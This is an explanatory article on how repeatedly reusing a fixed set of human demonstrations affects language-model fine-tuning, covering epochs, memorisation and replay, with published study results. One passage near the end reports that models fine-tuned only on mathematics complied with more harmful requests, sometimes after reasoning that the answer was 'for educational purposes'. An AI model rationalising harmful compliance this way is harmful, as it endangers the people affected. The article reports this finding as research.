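# Overfitting to a Fixed Set of Human Demonstrations Under Repeated Reuse

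## How demonstrations train a model, and four ways they are reused

A large language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Developers first train it on trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a base model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy instead of answering "Paris", as an assistant would.

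Developers train a model partly by showing it demonstrations, which are prompts paired with answers for the model to imitate. The people who write demonstrations or rank answers are called annotators, and a collection of demonstrations is called an instruction-tuning dataset. Good demonstrations are expensive to write but free to copy, so developers reuse them many times. This reuse may cause overfitting, where the model fits features of those particular examples, or of the people who wrote them, that do not hold for new cases.

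### From base model to assistant

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training of a pretrained model in order to raise the probability of the demonstrated answers. For a prompt x and an answer y of T tokens, the loss is

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₍before t₎), summed over t = 1, …, T

where θ stands for the model's parameters, on which p depends, and y₍before t₎ for the answer's earlier tokens. Training adjusts θ to make L smaller. A demonstrated token to which the model gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.99 adds only 0.01. Pretraining uses the same formula. What changes, as Lambert explains, is the data and the treatment of the prompt, whose tokens add nothing to the loss. The model therefore learns to produce answers and not questions.

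Every token of the answer counts in this sum, so the model is trained to reproduce the information the user asked for along with the opening pleasantry, the length, the bullet points and the annotator's favorite phrase. The formula does not separate what the task required from the habits of the person who wrote the answer.

Developers check whether a model is learning more than its training examples by computing the validation loss, which is the average negative log-probability the model gives to reference answers held out of training. If the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss rises, the model is overfitting by that measure. Other measures, such as human ratings, can give a different result.

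Imitation is usually only the start. Preference data are pairs of answers to one prompt, marked with the one that an annotator or a model preferred. From these, developers can train a reward model, which gives an answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Its loss for a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

so only the difference between the two scores matters. Reinforcement learning then changes the assistant to earn higher scores, minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for moving away from a reference model. The reference is normally the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning. Demonstrations thus keep a hold on the assistant after imitation has ended, because the penalty pulls it back towards the model they trained. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves.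 Both routes are forms of preference optimisation.

### The scale of InstructGPT's dataset

The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Its training set held 12,725 prompts, each with an annotator's answer. Annotators wrote 11,295 of the prompts, and customers wrote the other 1,430. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the project, or about 318 demonstrations per person if divided evenly. The supervised models went through the set 16 times, for a total of about 204,000 presentations.

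The figure of 318 overstates the amount of separate writing. Early on, annotators often wrote one general instruction, such as labelling the sentiment of a tweet, followed by several query-answer pairs. OpenAI turned K such pairs into K training examples, each with one pair as the target and the rest as context, so the same sentences recurred even within a single pass. The answers were also short. Answers to annotators' own prompts had a median length of 18 tokens and a mean of 38, while answers to customers' prompts averaged 88. Multiplying the mean lengths by the number of answers gives a total of roughly 555,000 tokens, about as much text as four novels.

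The figure of 16 passes applies to the models that OpenAI trained on demonstrations alone. The models usually called "InstructGPT", which went on to reinforcement learning, started from versions trained with only two passes over the demonstrations, or about 25,000 presentations, with some pretraining text mixed in. Ouyang and colleagues also used the demonstrations' average score as the zero point of the reward scale.

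### Epochs, rounds, seeds and inheritance

An epoch is one full pass over the training set, and repeating epochs is the simplest kind of reuse. Sixteen epochs is a lot by current standards. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory that publishes its data as well as its models, used two for the assistant it documents in *Tulu 3* (2024). A small part of a training mixture can still repeat far more often than the whole. Ai2's staff wrote answers by hand to 24 fixed prompts and included each answer ten times in the training set, so the model trained on each one 20 times over two epochs.

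Reuse also happens between runs. A training round is one cycle of generating or choosing data and training on it, and later rounds often reuse old material. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents an example in Ai2's later family of models. The ordinary chat model, Olmo 3 Instruct, starts from the fine-tuned version of the reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, and both draw on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote. At the 7-billion-parameter size, Think's fine-tuning data include 6,800 OpenAssistant prompts. Instruct's include 7,132, and 493 are used again for preference optimisation. Ai2 did not always keep the original answers when it reused prompts, and for Think it had the model DeepSeek R1 write new ones. With InstructGPT, OpenAI reused the human answers themselves. It trained a first version on part of the demonstrations, released it in early 2021, gathered the prompts that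 users typed, and then trained again on the larger set.

A third use of human text is as a seed for synthetic data. For *Tulu 3*, Ai2 wanted the model to obey checkable constraints, such as a required number of paragraphs. Staff wrote 33 example instructions covering 25 types of constraint. They then prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o with one of these examples and a short description of an imaginary person, and asked for a similar instruction. GPT-4o also wrote the answers. This produced 29,980 synthetic pairs, about 900 for every human-written instruction. The human-written examples determine which kinds of request the data contain, but the model learns to imitate GPT-4o's wording.

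Finally, later models and other developers inherit existing datasets. Ai2 used 7,132 conversations from OpenAssistant, a 2023 dataset, in Tülu 3 in 2024 and the same number in Olmo 3 Instruct in 2025. In October 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative listed 7,028 of them in the fine-tuning data for *Apertus 1.5* (2026), under a label that credits Ai2's earlier mixtures. Researchers also reuse mixtures. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026), a study of creativity, started from Ai2's base model and based its own fine-tuning on the Olmo 3 Instruct mixture. A volunteer who answered a question in 2023 may therefore still be shaping new models, and nobody can count how many because anyone can download the data.

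### How much of the data people still write

Annotators wrote every answer in InstructGPT's set. Lambert estimates that a typical recipe of that time used about 10,000 examples, mostly human-written, while Tülu 3 used about a million, mostly synthetic. The published counts allow a closer estimate, though it depends on what counts as human writing.

Tülu 3's fine-tuning mixture has 939,344 examples. Three parts of it are clearly conversational answers that people wrote: the 7,132 from OpenAssistant, 9,500 from No Robots (written by paid expert annotators), and the 240 copies of hand-written answers. Together they make up 1.8% of the mixture. Adding the 100,000 examples from Aya, a multilingual collection that volunteer speakers wrote or edited, raises the share to about 12%. Adding FLAN, which recasts older academic datasets as instructions, raises it to about 22%. FLAN's answers mostly come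 from human labels, but many are a word or a multiple-choice option inside a template, and they show much less of a person's writing style than a written reply does.

The same calculation for Olmo 3 Instruct, a year later, gives much lower percentages. Its mixture has 2,152,112 examples and no longer includes No Robots. OpenAssistant and 69 fixed prompts make up about 0.3% of the mixture, if people wrote the answers to those prompts as they did for Tülu 3. Adding Aya raises the share to 5%, and adding FLAN as well raises it to 9%. The number of human-written conversation examples also fell, from about 16,900 in Tülu 3 to about 7,200. Olmo 3 Think keeps the OpenAssistant and Aya prompts but uses answers from DeepSeek R1, which leaves almost no human-written answers. In Apertus 1.5, the OpenAssistant examples are 0.2% of the 3.7 million text examples.

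People still supply many of the questions. About 302,000 of Olmo 3 Instruct's prompts, 14% of the total, come from WildChat, a record of real users talking to chatbots. But models have largely taken over ranking the answers as well. For much of its preference data, Ai2 treated a large model's answer as preferred and a much smaller model's answer as rejected, without having a judge compare them. Models such as GPT-4o learned partly from human annotators, so human habits can still reach these mixtures indirectly.

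Training recipes in 2026 add more stages. Lambert describes developers fine-tuning one general model, training specialist copies of it with more examples and much more reinforcement learning, and then training a single final model to match the specialists. Kimi K3 had nine specialists, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten. Leading closed models, including ChatGPT and Claude, also go through many rounds of training, but their developers have not released the full recipes. The shares above are for open models, and OpenAI and Anthropic may buy more human writing.

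### Three faults that further passes leave in place

A fixed set of demonstrations can be a poor guide to what users want if it has too few examples, if it comes from too few annotators, or if its annotators differ as a group from the users.

A simple model keeps these apart. Take one measurable trait, say the length of an answer, and suppose that J annotators each write m answers. Let σ₁² be the variance between annotators, some of whom are wordier than others, and σ₂² the variance among the answers of one annotator. Let b be the gap between the average taste of the pool from which the annotators come and the average taste of the users. If the dataset's mean length serves as an estimate of what users want, its expected squared error is

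b² + σ₁²/J + σ₂²/(J·m)

Too few examples make the last term large. The middle term comes from annotator effects, which are regularities in the data caused by one annotator's habits rather than the task. The term b² comes from shared bias, a tendency that most annotators share but the intended population lacks.

With InstructGPT's numbers (J = 40 and m = 318) and equal variances, the middle term is 318 times the last one. Doubling the number of answers from the same 40 people would barely reduce the error. Hiring 40 more people would halve the middle term, but b would not change if they came from the same pool.

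An average over a whole dataset can hide a shortage of particular types of example. A type of request that makes up one in 10,000 will appear about once among 12,725 demonstrations. Datasets with millions of examples can have the same problem. In a trial for *Apertus 1.5*, five-fold replay of instruction data led to overfitting on the small subsets of refusals.

In a test relevant to the number of annotators, Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on the rankings of four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of the groups they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%. The gap of under three points suggests that the annotators' rankings had a good deal in common, though the test did not cover the demonstrations they wrote. The test also cannot detect a bias shared by all five groups, which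 were hired through the same process, because such a bias would raise both figures. The annotators were mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia, and OpenAI's customers may not have resembled them.

The number of epochs appears nowhere in the error formula. Going through n examples k times is the same as training once on a dataset with k copies of each, and the average loss over that larger dataset is

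(1/kn) Σᵢ k·Lᵢ = (1/n) Σᵢ Lᵢ

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i. The copies cancel. Further passes move the model closer to the minimum of this function, but they do not move the minimum. After 16 epochs, the rare request has still had one answer from one annotator.

Information theory gives the same result in a more general form. If the dataset D is the only route by which facts about the users' wishes P reach the model during fine-tuning, the data-processing inequality says that

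I(P; θₖ | θ₀) ≤ I(P; D | θ₀)

for every number of passes k, where I is mutual information, θ₀ the pretrained model and θₖ the model after k passes. However long the training goes on, the model cannot end up with more information about the users than the dataset held.

After one pass, a model has usually learned less than the demonstrations contain, so more epochs can help. Ouyang and colleagues found that extra epochs raised human ratings, even though validation loss got worse after the first. But each extra pass trains the model on everything in the demonstrations, including the habits of the 40 people who wrote them.

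## Many passes over the same examples

OpenAI trained its supervised models on the InstructGPT demonstrations for 16 epochs. Validation loss got worse after the first epoch, but annotators' ratings and reward model scores kept improving. Ouyang and colleagues chose the final version by reward model score, whereas choosing by validation loss would have meant stopping after one epoch.

Other researchers have since found the same split between loss and performance, but their advice differs. One group got its best results from 16 or 32 passes over a small dataset. Another recommends stopping after about two passes and adding new examples.

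### How loss can worsen while answers improve

Suppose a model answers ten questions that have two options each. At first it gives the right option a probability of 0.6 on seven questions and 0.4 on the other three. If it always picks the likelier option, it gets 70% right. Its average loss is

−(7 ln 0.6 + 3 ln 0.4)/10 ≈ 0.63

After more training, it gives the right option a probability of 0.98 on eight questions and 0.01 on two. It now gets 80% right, but its loss is

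−(8 ln 0.98 + 2 ln 0.01)/10 ≈ 0.94

The model makes fewer mistakes, but it makes them with more confidence. Each old mistake added 0.92 to the total loss and each new one adds 4.6, so two mistakes now produce 98% of the loss. Accuracy doesn't reflect this confidence because it depends only on which option the model rates as likelier.

For written answers, validation loss and human ratings can also diverge because a prompt usually has many good answers. Validation loss measures only the probability the model assigns to one of them, word for word. A model that usually opens summaries one way will assign a low probability to a reference that opens differently, even if both summaries are good. Annotators rate the summary the model writes.

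Better ratings from OpenAI's annotators do not prove that the extra passes served customers better, though. The raters came from the same team that wrote the demonstrations, and the reward model was trained on that team's rankings. A model that moved closer to the team's tastes with every pass would score higher with both the raters and the reward model, whether or not customers shared those tastes. OpenAI also showed answers from its finished models to annotators who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original team did. But that test did not compare a model trained for one epoch with one trained for 16.

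Overfitting harmed InstructGPT's reward model. An annotator ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs, with each answer in three to eight of them. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within one epoch, because a single pass trained it on each answer several times. Ouyang and colleagues fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt in a single update. Accuracy on held-out pairs then improved along with the loss. A worse validation loss therefore sometimes means worse performance, and developers have to test performance directly to find out whether it does.

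### Where dozens of passes helped

Repetition did especially well in an experiment by Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), reported in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. The demonstrations were all model-written reasoning traces, which work through a problem at length before giving an answer. They came from Ai2's Olmo 3 data and covered mathematics, code, instruction following and general conversation.

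The researchers drew samples of 200, 400, 800 and so on up to 51,200 examples, each containing all the smaller ones. They trained three base models, starting afresh each time, and every run in the main comparison made 51,200 updates, each on one example. A run could therefore see 51,200 examples once, 3,200 examples 16 times, or 400 examples 128 times. They chose the learning rate (the size of the training steps) that worked best for the single-pass run, which if anything should have favoured that run.

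The tests were the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with token accuracy in brackets. Token accuracy is the share of tokens in a sample of training answers that matched the model's top prediction.

| Epochs | Examples | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
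|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 (75.7) | 15.0 (76.6) | 8.4 (76.6) |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 (84.1) | 25.4 (84.2) | 21.8 (88.5) |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 (92.2) | 33.4 (91.6) | 29.1 (96.1) |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 (98.0) | 37.6 (97.7) | 25.7 (99.9) |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 (100) | 36.2 (100) | 22.9 (100) |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 (100) | 30.4 (100) | 12.4 (100) |

One pass over the largest sample gave the worst result for all three models. Olmo 3 7B more than doubled its accuracy when it saw a sixteenth of the examples 16 times each. The gains ended around when token accuracy on the training answers reached 100%, so Kopiczko and colleagues suggest stopping training then. At exactly 100%, a model that always chose the most likely token would recite each training answer in full when given its prompt, though outsiders trying to extract the text may not have the prompt. Validation loss rose substantially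 over the same range, as it had for InstructGPT.

Qwen3-4B's accuracy peaked at 8 epochs and had fallen by more than half by 128 epochs. The model had 6,400 distinct examples at 8 epochs but only 400 at 128, so the experiment cannot show whether the drop came from too many passes or too few examples. The learning rate, which was 50% higher than that of the other two models, may also have contributed.

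Much of the improvement came from models learning to finish their answers. The researchers cut off answers at 30,000 tokens, and an unfinished answer could not count as correct. Averaged over the three tests, Olmo 3 7B finished 24% of its answers after a single pass, and models trained for 32 epochs finished about 89%. For GPQA, Kopiczko and colleagues also report how often the finished answers were right. Over 792 attempts, the share that finished rose from 31% after one epoch to 62% after four and 99% after 16, while accuracy among the finished answers was 43%, 46% and 41%. If the single-pass model had finished as often as the 16-epoch model and kept its 43% accuracy, it would have scored about 42% overall, slightly above the 16-epoch model's 40%. That estimate may be a little too high, since the single-pass model may have finished mainly on easier questions. Still, there is little sign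 that repetition made the model better at science. Repetition may have improved its mathematics more, but there is no such breakdown for those problems.

Kopiczko and colleagues sorted traces on mathematics problems by whether the final answer was correct, and trained Olmo 3 7B on each group separately. After 16 passes over 400 examples, the model trained on wrong traces scored higher than the one trained on correct traces on AIME 2024 (40.0% to 37.3%) and GPQA (29.3% to 23.4%), and slightly lower on AIME 2025 (33.3% to 34.2%). The wrong traces probably came from harder problems, which may have made up for their errors. But if the model had mainly been learning the solutions, 16 passes over wrong ones should have lowered its scores. More likely it was learning how to set out, continue and end a long piece of reasoning, while relying on pretraining for the mathematics. An assistant that learns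 an opinion or a tone from its demonstrations has no equivalent way to work out the right one.

### Where two passes were enough

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) gives nearly the opposite advice. The researchers work at Baseten, which trains and runs models for other businesses, and they used four tasks from its customers, including customer support and property leasing. Each task had 5,000 examples. A model wrote the answers and revised each one until an automated judge, which Baseten built with the customer, accepted it. The researchers then trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models for one, two, four or eight epochs.

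For every model and task, validation loss reached its lowest point by about the second epoch and then rose until the eighth, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. The judges' scores held steady or rose. These results resemble InstructGPT's. But O'Neill and colleagues also used IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as a word limit or a required format. IFEval scores fell with more epochs in about half of the combinations. In the worst reported case, Qwen3-8B scored 0.78 before training on customer support, 0.73 after two epochs, and 0.34 after eight.

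The scores from the customers' judges did not reflect this loss. Each judge had also selected the training answers, so its scores measure whether the model still produces the kind of answers that judge accepts. A model can keep doing that while getting worse at everything else. After the longest training, scores on the three tasks a model had not trained on were 0.05 to 0.44 lower than at the start.

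The researchers also compared repeated examples with fresh ones. With the number of presentations held equal, in all 12 comparisons 10,000 examples gave a lower validation loss than 5,000 examples shown twice as often, by 16% on average. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 examples lowered the loss in all 18 comparisons, by 5.9% on average. The researchers advise adding examples when possible and staying near two epochs however large the dataset gets.

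### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. All 30 wins for fresh data are on validation loss. Validation loss also rose with the number of epochs in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, so they would have preferred fewer passes too if they had gone by that measure.

The starting models also differed. Kopiczko and colleagues began with base models, which had a lot to gain. Baseten's Qwen model already scored 0.78 on IFEval. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports only 0.55 for the base version of Qwen3-8B, even with a more lenient scoring rule. Baseten's model had therefore almost certainly already been instruction-tuned, and further training could damage what it had learned from that.

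Ren and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to that of Kopiczko and colleagues, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model and mathematics traces generated by a larger Qwen model. All runs had 640 updates. Eight passes over about 2,500 examples gave a score of 61.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 48.0% for one pass over 20,000. Eight passes over all 20,000 gave the best score, 66.0%, but this run used larger batches and so processed eight times as much text as each of the other two. Both repetition and additional examples can therefore help when training starts from a base model.

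Instruction following changed in the opposite direction from Baseten's results. The base model's IFEval score fell from 64.2% to 59.8% after one pass over the 20,000 examples, but reached 68.9% after eight. Ren and colleagues saw this pattern on several tests outside mathematics, with scores falling early in training, then recovering and ending above where they began. Answers became much longer during the fall and shorter during the recovery, which fits the idea that the models were learning to end their responses. After only one pass, the training would have seemed harmful. Recovery is not guaranteed, however. InternLM2.5-20B, another base model, started at 51.1% on IFEval and ended at 46.9%.

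Some of the damage attributed to repetition comes from the learning rate. Developers usually shrink it towards zero over a run, so the last passes change the model little. When Ren and colleagues did this, most scores were stable or still rising after 16 epochs. When they held the rate constant, some scores fell late in training, and with a constant rate twice as high, even mathematics got worse. O'Neill and colleagues made one eight-epoch run with a constant rate on the customer support task. The model ended at 0.15 on IFEval, compared with 0.39 for a run with a shrinking rate, although the two had nearly the same validation loss. Even 0.39 is half the model's original score, so the learning rate cannot explain all of the damage.

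The type of task probably matters as well. Baseten's answers averaged between about 170 and 3,000 tokens, depending on the customer. A model that already behaves as an assistant knows how to end an answer of that length, so it could not gain from learning to do so, which accounted for most of the GPQA improvement. But InstructGPT's human-written answers were shorter still, and OpenAI's annotators preferred the models that had trained on them for more epochs, starting from base GPT-3. This suggests that the starting point matters more than the length of the answers, though none of these studies trained base and tuned models side by side on both kinds of data.

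### What a repeated example is worth

Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, put a number on the value of repetition. Take a model that trains for K epochs on N examples, and find the smallest number N′ of examples that would give the same test loss in a single pass. The effective reuse rate is

E(K, N) = N′/N

If three passes over 1,000 examples do as well as one pass over 2,800, the rate is 2.8.

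They work out this rate for linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of d features. Let σ² be the variance of the noise in the answers, λ the smallest variance among the features and S the sum of all their variances. With the best constant learning rate for each run, the error above the unavoidable minimum is approximately

(σ²S/8λ) · log(KN)/(KN), when K is much smaller than log N

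σ²d/(2N), when K is much larger than log N

The first expression depends only on the product KN, so a second pass is worth about as much as N new examples, and E is close to K. In the second expression K has disappeared, and only new examples can reduce the error. Setting the error of a single pass over N′ examples equal to the second expression gives the ceiling:

E ≈ (S/4λd) · log N

Larger datasets can therefore be repeated more times, but the ceiling rises slowly. Going from 10,000 examples to 100 million only doubles it. The logarithmic growth also depends on the learning rate being constant. Yan and colleagues show that with a shrinking rate, which all four fine-tuning studies above mainly used, the ceiling is at most a constant set by the features.

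They checked the idea by pretraining language models on up to 2 billion tokens of distinct text. Repeated text began to fall behind fresh text after about 4.8 epochs with 500 million tokens, 5.2 with 1 billion and 5.8 with 2 billion. Each doubling of the data added roughly half an epoch. A well-known formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted in 2023 does not account for dataset size. Under that formula, four passes are worth 3.7 times the original data in fresh text, and any number of passes is worth at most 16.4 times.

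Neither formula transfers easily to demonstrations. InstructGPT's answers totaled roughly 555,000 tokens, and the smallest dataset in these experiments was hundreds of times larger. Extending Yan and colleagues' fitted line down to that size gives a negative number of epochs. Their theory also assumes the best learning rate for every K, so extra passes can become useless but never harmful, whereas in practice the loss often goes back up.

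### Repeating one part of a mixture

Developers often repeat only a small part of their data, as Ai2 did with its 24 hand-written answers. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied this in pretraining by training models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on educational web pages. In every run with repetition, 90% of the tokens came from documents that appeared once, and 10% came from a smaller pool that appeared R times. The pool shrank as R increased, so the total amount of repeated text stayed the same.

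The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. For the largest model, the worst case was a pool of about 4.5 million tokens that appeared about 155 times. It reached only the loss that a run without repetition would reach with 67% of the computation. Across all the models, the worst repeat counts raised the loss by only 1% to 4.2%, but by that stage even a small improvement in loss takes a lot of computation.

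Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduce this pattern in a linear regression where the model sees only some of the features that determine the answer. The missing features act as noise. Across different examples this noise tends to cancel out, but the r copies of a repeated example all carry the same noise. If Cᵤ is the matrix of summed feature products for the examples that appear once, and C_d the same for one copy of each repeated example, the expected test error is proportional to

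1 + tr[(Cᵤ + rC_d)⁻¹ (Cᵤ + r²C_d) (Cᵤ + rC_d)⁻¹]

Repeating examples r times gives them r times the normal weight in the fit but multiplies the variance of their noise by r². A few repeats have little effect. With a tiny pool and many repeats, the model fits the examples exactly and the powers of r cancel, so the harm is confined to a few directions. Between these cases, the pool has enough weight to distort the fit but is too varied for the model to fit without wider harm.

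Larger models did worst at lower repeat counts. The model with 344 million parameters did worst at about 155 repeats, compared with 1,400 for the one with 34 million. Extending the fitted trend to a 7-billion-parameter model would put the worst point near eight repeats, but such a model is 20 times the size of the largest one in the experiment, and the researchers warn against using the trend for exact predictions at very large sizes. Ai2's hand-written answers appeared 20 times each but made up only about 0.03% of the examples, so they probably had little effect on the overall loss. They could have affected the specific behaviour they teach much more, and an average loss would hardly show it.

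### Mixing in earlier data

One remedy is replay, mixing text from an earlier stage of training into the fine-tuning data. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) tested replay on models with 150 million parameters, pretrained on ordinary web text and then fine-tuned on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions.

Without replay, the models could go through the new text 64 times before validation loss began to rise, compared with one epoch for InstructGPT and about two at Baseten. InstructGPT's largest model had more than 1,000 times as many parameters as these models and about a seventh as much text to learn from, which should make memorising easier. But size alone does not explain the difference, since at Baseten a 1.7-billion-parameter model overfitted faster than the 8-billion-parameter ones.

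Replay lowered the loss on the new text itself, which is surprising because it makes the training data less like the task. To do equally well without replay, the models would have needed up to 1.87 times as much of the new text, although for code the factor was only 1.09. Kotha and Liang suggest that replay softens the sudden change in data at the start of fine-tuning, when loss jumps. They also suggest that it may keep the model from fitting noise in a small sample. In a toy regression with 400 features, fine-tuning on fewer than 400 noisy examples made predictions worse than random guessing, and adding pretraining examples greatly reduced the problem. A carefully chosen penalty on large weights worked even better in the toy case, but the equivalent for language models, weight decay, helped very little.

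Replay also worked with human demonstrations. Kotha and Liang fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on recordings of people carrying out tasks on websites. Replaying general instruction-following data improved the model's accuracy, which was 32.9% without replay, by up to 4.5%. Replay also reduced forgetting of ordinary web text in the smaller models. It might therefore prevent some of the decline in instruction following that O'Neill and colleagues observed, but they did not try it.

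### What the tests leave out

Nearly all of these experiments measured skills, such as solving a problem, obeying a word limit or predicting the next token. None tracked how an assistant's opinions, tone or favorite phrases changed from one epoch to the next. Most also used answers written by models. The exceptions are InstructGPT's demonstrations and the website recordings, which came from humans, but the recordings contain few opinions.

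Ren and colleagues found that safety got worse while reasoning improved. Their training data contained only mathematics, yet afterwards the models complied with more harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the answer was for educational purposes. Safety declined much more when the training answers included the reasoning than when the researchers removed it. That comparison varied the format of the answers, so it does not show how much of the decline came from repetition.

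Kopiczko and colleagues found that entropy fell as the number of epochs rose, meaning that the model concentrated its probability on fewer possible next tokens. This does little harm on a mathematics problem with one right answer, but it could also matter for values. On a question where reasonable people disagree, a model with lower entropy may give the same view nearly every time. If that view came from one annotator's demonstration, users would hear it far more often than a survey of annotators would justify.

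Validation loss would not reveal this, because the same annotators normally write both the training and validation answers. OpenAI split InstructGPT's training and validation data by customer, so no customer's prompts appeared in both sets. That split tests whether the model can handle new customers, but if an annotator who liked a certain phrase wrote answers for both sets, learning the phrase would lower the validation loss. To detect the habit, researchers would have to split the data by annotator and test the model after each epoch on answers from annotators it had not trained on.

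## What a model memorises from demonstrations

A model trained on the same demonstrations many times can often reproduce some of them. How many depends on the number of repeats, the model, the text, and how closely a copy must match before researchers count it. The choice of matching standard can change the result tenfold.

### How close a copy has to be

The strictest standard is verbatim memorisation. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) split a training text into a beginning and a continuation of 50 tokens, or about 25 words. A model has memorised the continuation if it reproduces it exactly when given the beginning and always choosing the most likely next token.

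Approximate memorisation allows small differences. A common measure is the Levenshtein similarity,

1 − d(A, B)/max(|A|, |B|)

where d is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn text A into text B, and |A| and |B| are their lengths. A usual threshold is 0.9.

Semantic memorisation means reproducing content in any wording. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Extracting alignment data in open models* with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Identical texts have a similarity score of 1, and they counted anything above 0.95 as memorised.

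One of their examples shows how far these measures can disagree. OLMo 2, an earlier model from Ai2, generated a multiple-choice problem asking for the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432. Its training data contain the same problem with the same right answer in the same position, but with four different wrong options and a different phrase introducing the working. The Levenshtein similarity is 0.699, too low to count, while the embedding similarity is 0.986. The generated text is almost certainly a copy, because the working in both versions prints exponents as ordinary digits, so that 12³ appears as "(12)3".

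Embedding similarity can also overstate memorisation. A generated problem about a discount on saris scored 0.98 against a training example, but the model had memorised only the question. It calculated the price as 324, while the training example gives the correct figure, 342.

With any of these measures, a model may also match a training text only because the text is easy to guess. Researchers can check this with a model that never trained on it. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) counted an example as memorised only if such a control model failed to produce it. The check can matter a lot. In *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model to summarise news and found that 22.3% of its outputs overlapped with the rest of the articles they had prompted it with, or with other training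 articles. Before fine-tuning, the figure was already 14.0%. Nearly all of the increase was paraphrase, and word-for-word copying made up less than one percentage point.

### Training examples in OLMo 2's output

OLMo 2's fine-tuning set has 939,344 examples, the same number as Tülu 3's. If the two sets are largely the same, only about 2% of the examples are conversational answers that people wrote, so Barbero and colleagues' results mostly concern text from models and from older academic datasets.

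Researchers had the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 generate questions and answers without showing it any training text, then looked up the closest training example for each. By string similarity, almost none of 100,000 generated texts counted as memorised. Comparing a million texts by their embeddings gave a much higher rate. The researchers plot the scores rather than giving a single percentage, but they estimate that string matching undercounts memorisation at least tenfold. In a sample of 1,000 texts, the average score was 0.892, so a typical text resembled a training example without counting as a copy.

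The tenfold estimate depends on the 0.95 threshold, which the researchers chose by looking at examples. One match at about that level pairs a problem about Emily, who was 54 inches tall last year, with a training problem where she was 55 inches tall. A developer worried about leaked data would reasonably call this a copy, but the model solved its own version correctly, so it could do more than repeat the stored answer.

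OLMo 2 reproduced questions as well as answers, even though the loss in supervised fine-tuning normally leaves out the question's tokens. Barbero and colleagues suggest a way this could happen. A training step of size η on the answer A to a question Q changes the log-probability of the question by approximately

η ∇log P(A | Q) · ∇log P(Q)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. If the two gradients point in partly the same direction, the product is positive, and learning the answer makes the question more likely too. Earlier training may also have contributed. The researchers found that the model was more likely to reproduce examples when similar ones had appeared before fine-tuning, at stages where the loss usually covers every token.

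They then filtered the generated texts and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter base model on about 930,000 of them. On seven of eight benchmarks, the resulting model scored within five percentage points of the same base model fine-tuned on the original data. On the eighth, which tested instruction following, it scored 50% compared with 66%. Fine-tuning on the generated texts therefore gave most of the benefit of fine-tuning on the originals, as measured by these benchmarks. This result alone does not prove that the generated texts were copies, since new examples of the same kinds might have worked as well.

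### Repetition, size and rarity

Carlini and colleagues measured memorisation in models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, pretrained on 825 gigabytes of text. They tested a sample chosen to include many repeated passages. Each tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages the model could complete verbatim by 19 percentage points. The share also rose with the logarithm of the number of copies and with the length of the prompt. The largest model completed 33% of passages when prompted with 50 tokens and 65% when prompted with 450, so a test with short prompts can miss much of what a model has memorised.

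A model can memorise text that appears only a few times in its fine-tuning data. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) put email addresses and phone numbers into a fine-tuning set and tested whether models could complete them from the preceding text. In one experiment, they varied only the number of copies of the same 50 items. Gemma-2-2B reproduced none of the items with one copy, 36% with five, 90% with ten and 98% with 50.

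Training lasted up to three epochs, so five copies meant up to 15 exposures, about as many as each demonstration had in InstructGPT's supervised training. Most demonstrations are longer than an email address, which should make them harder to recite in full, though many of InstructGPT's were short. The number of passes seems to matter more than the size of the dataset. Kopiczko and colleagues' models reached full token accuracy on training answers by 32 epochs, and accuracy was nearly perfect after 16 whether the dataset had 200 examples or 3,200.

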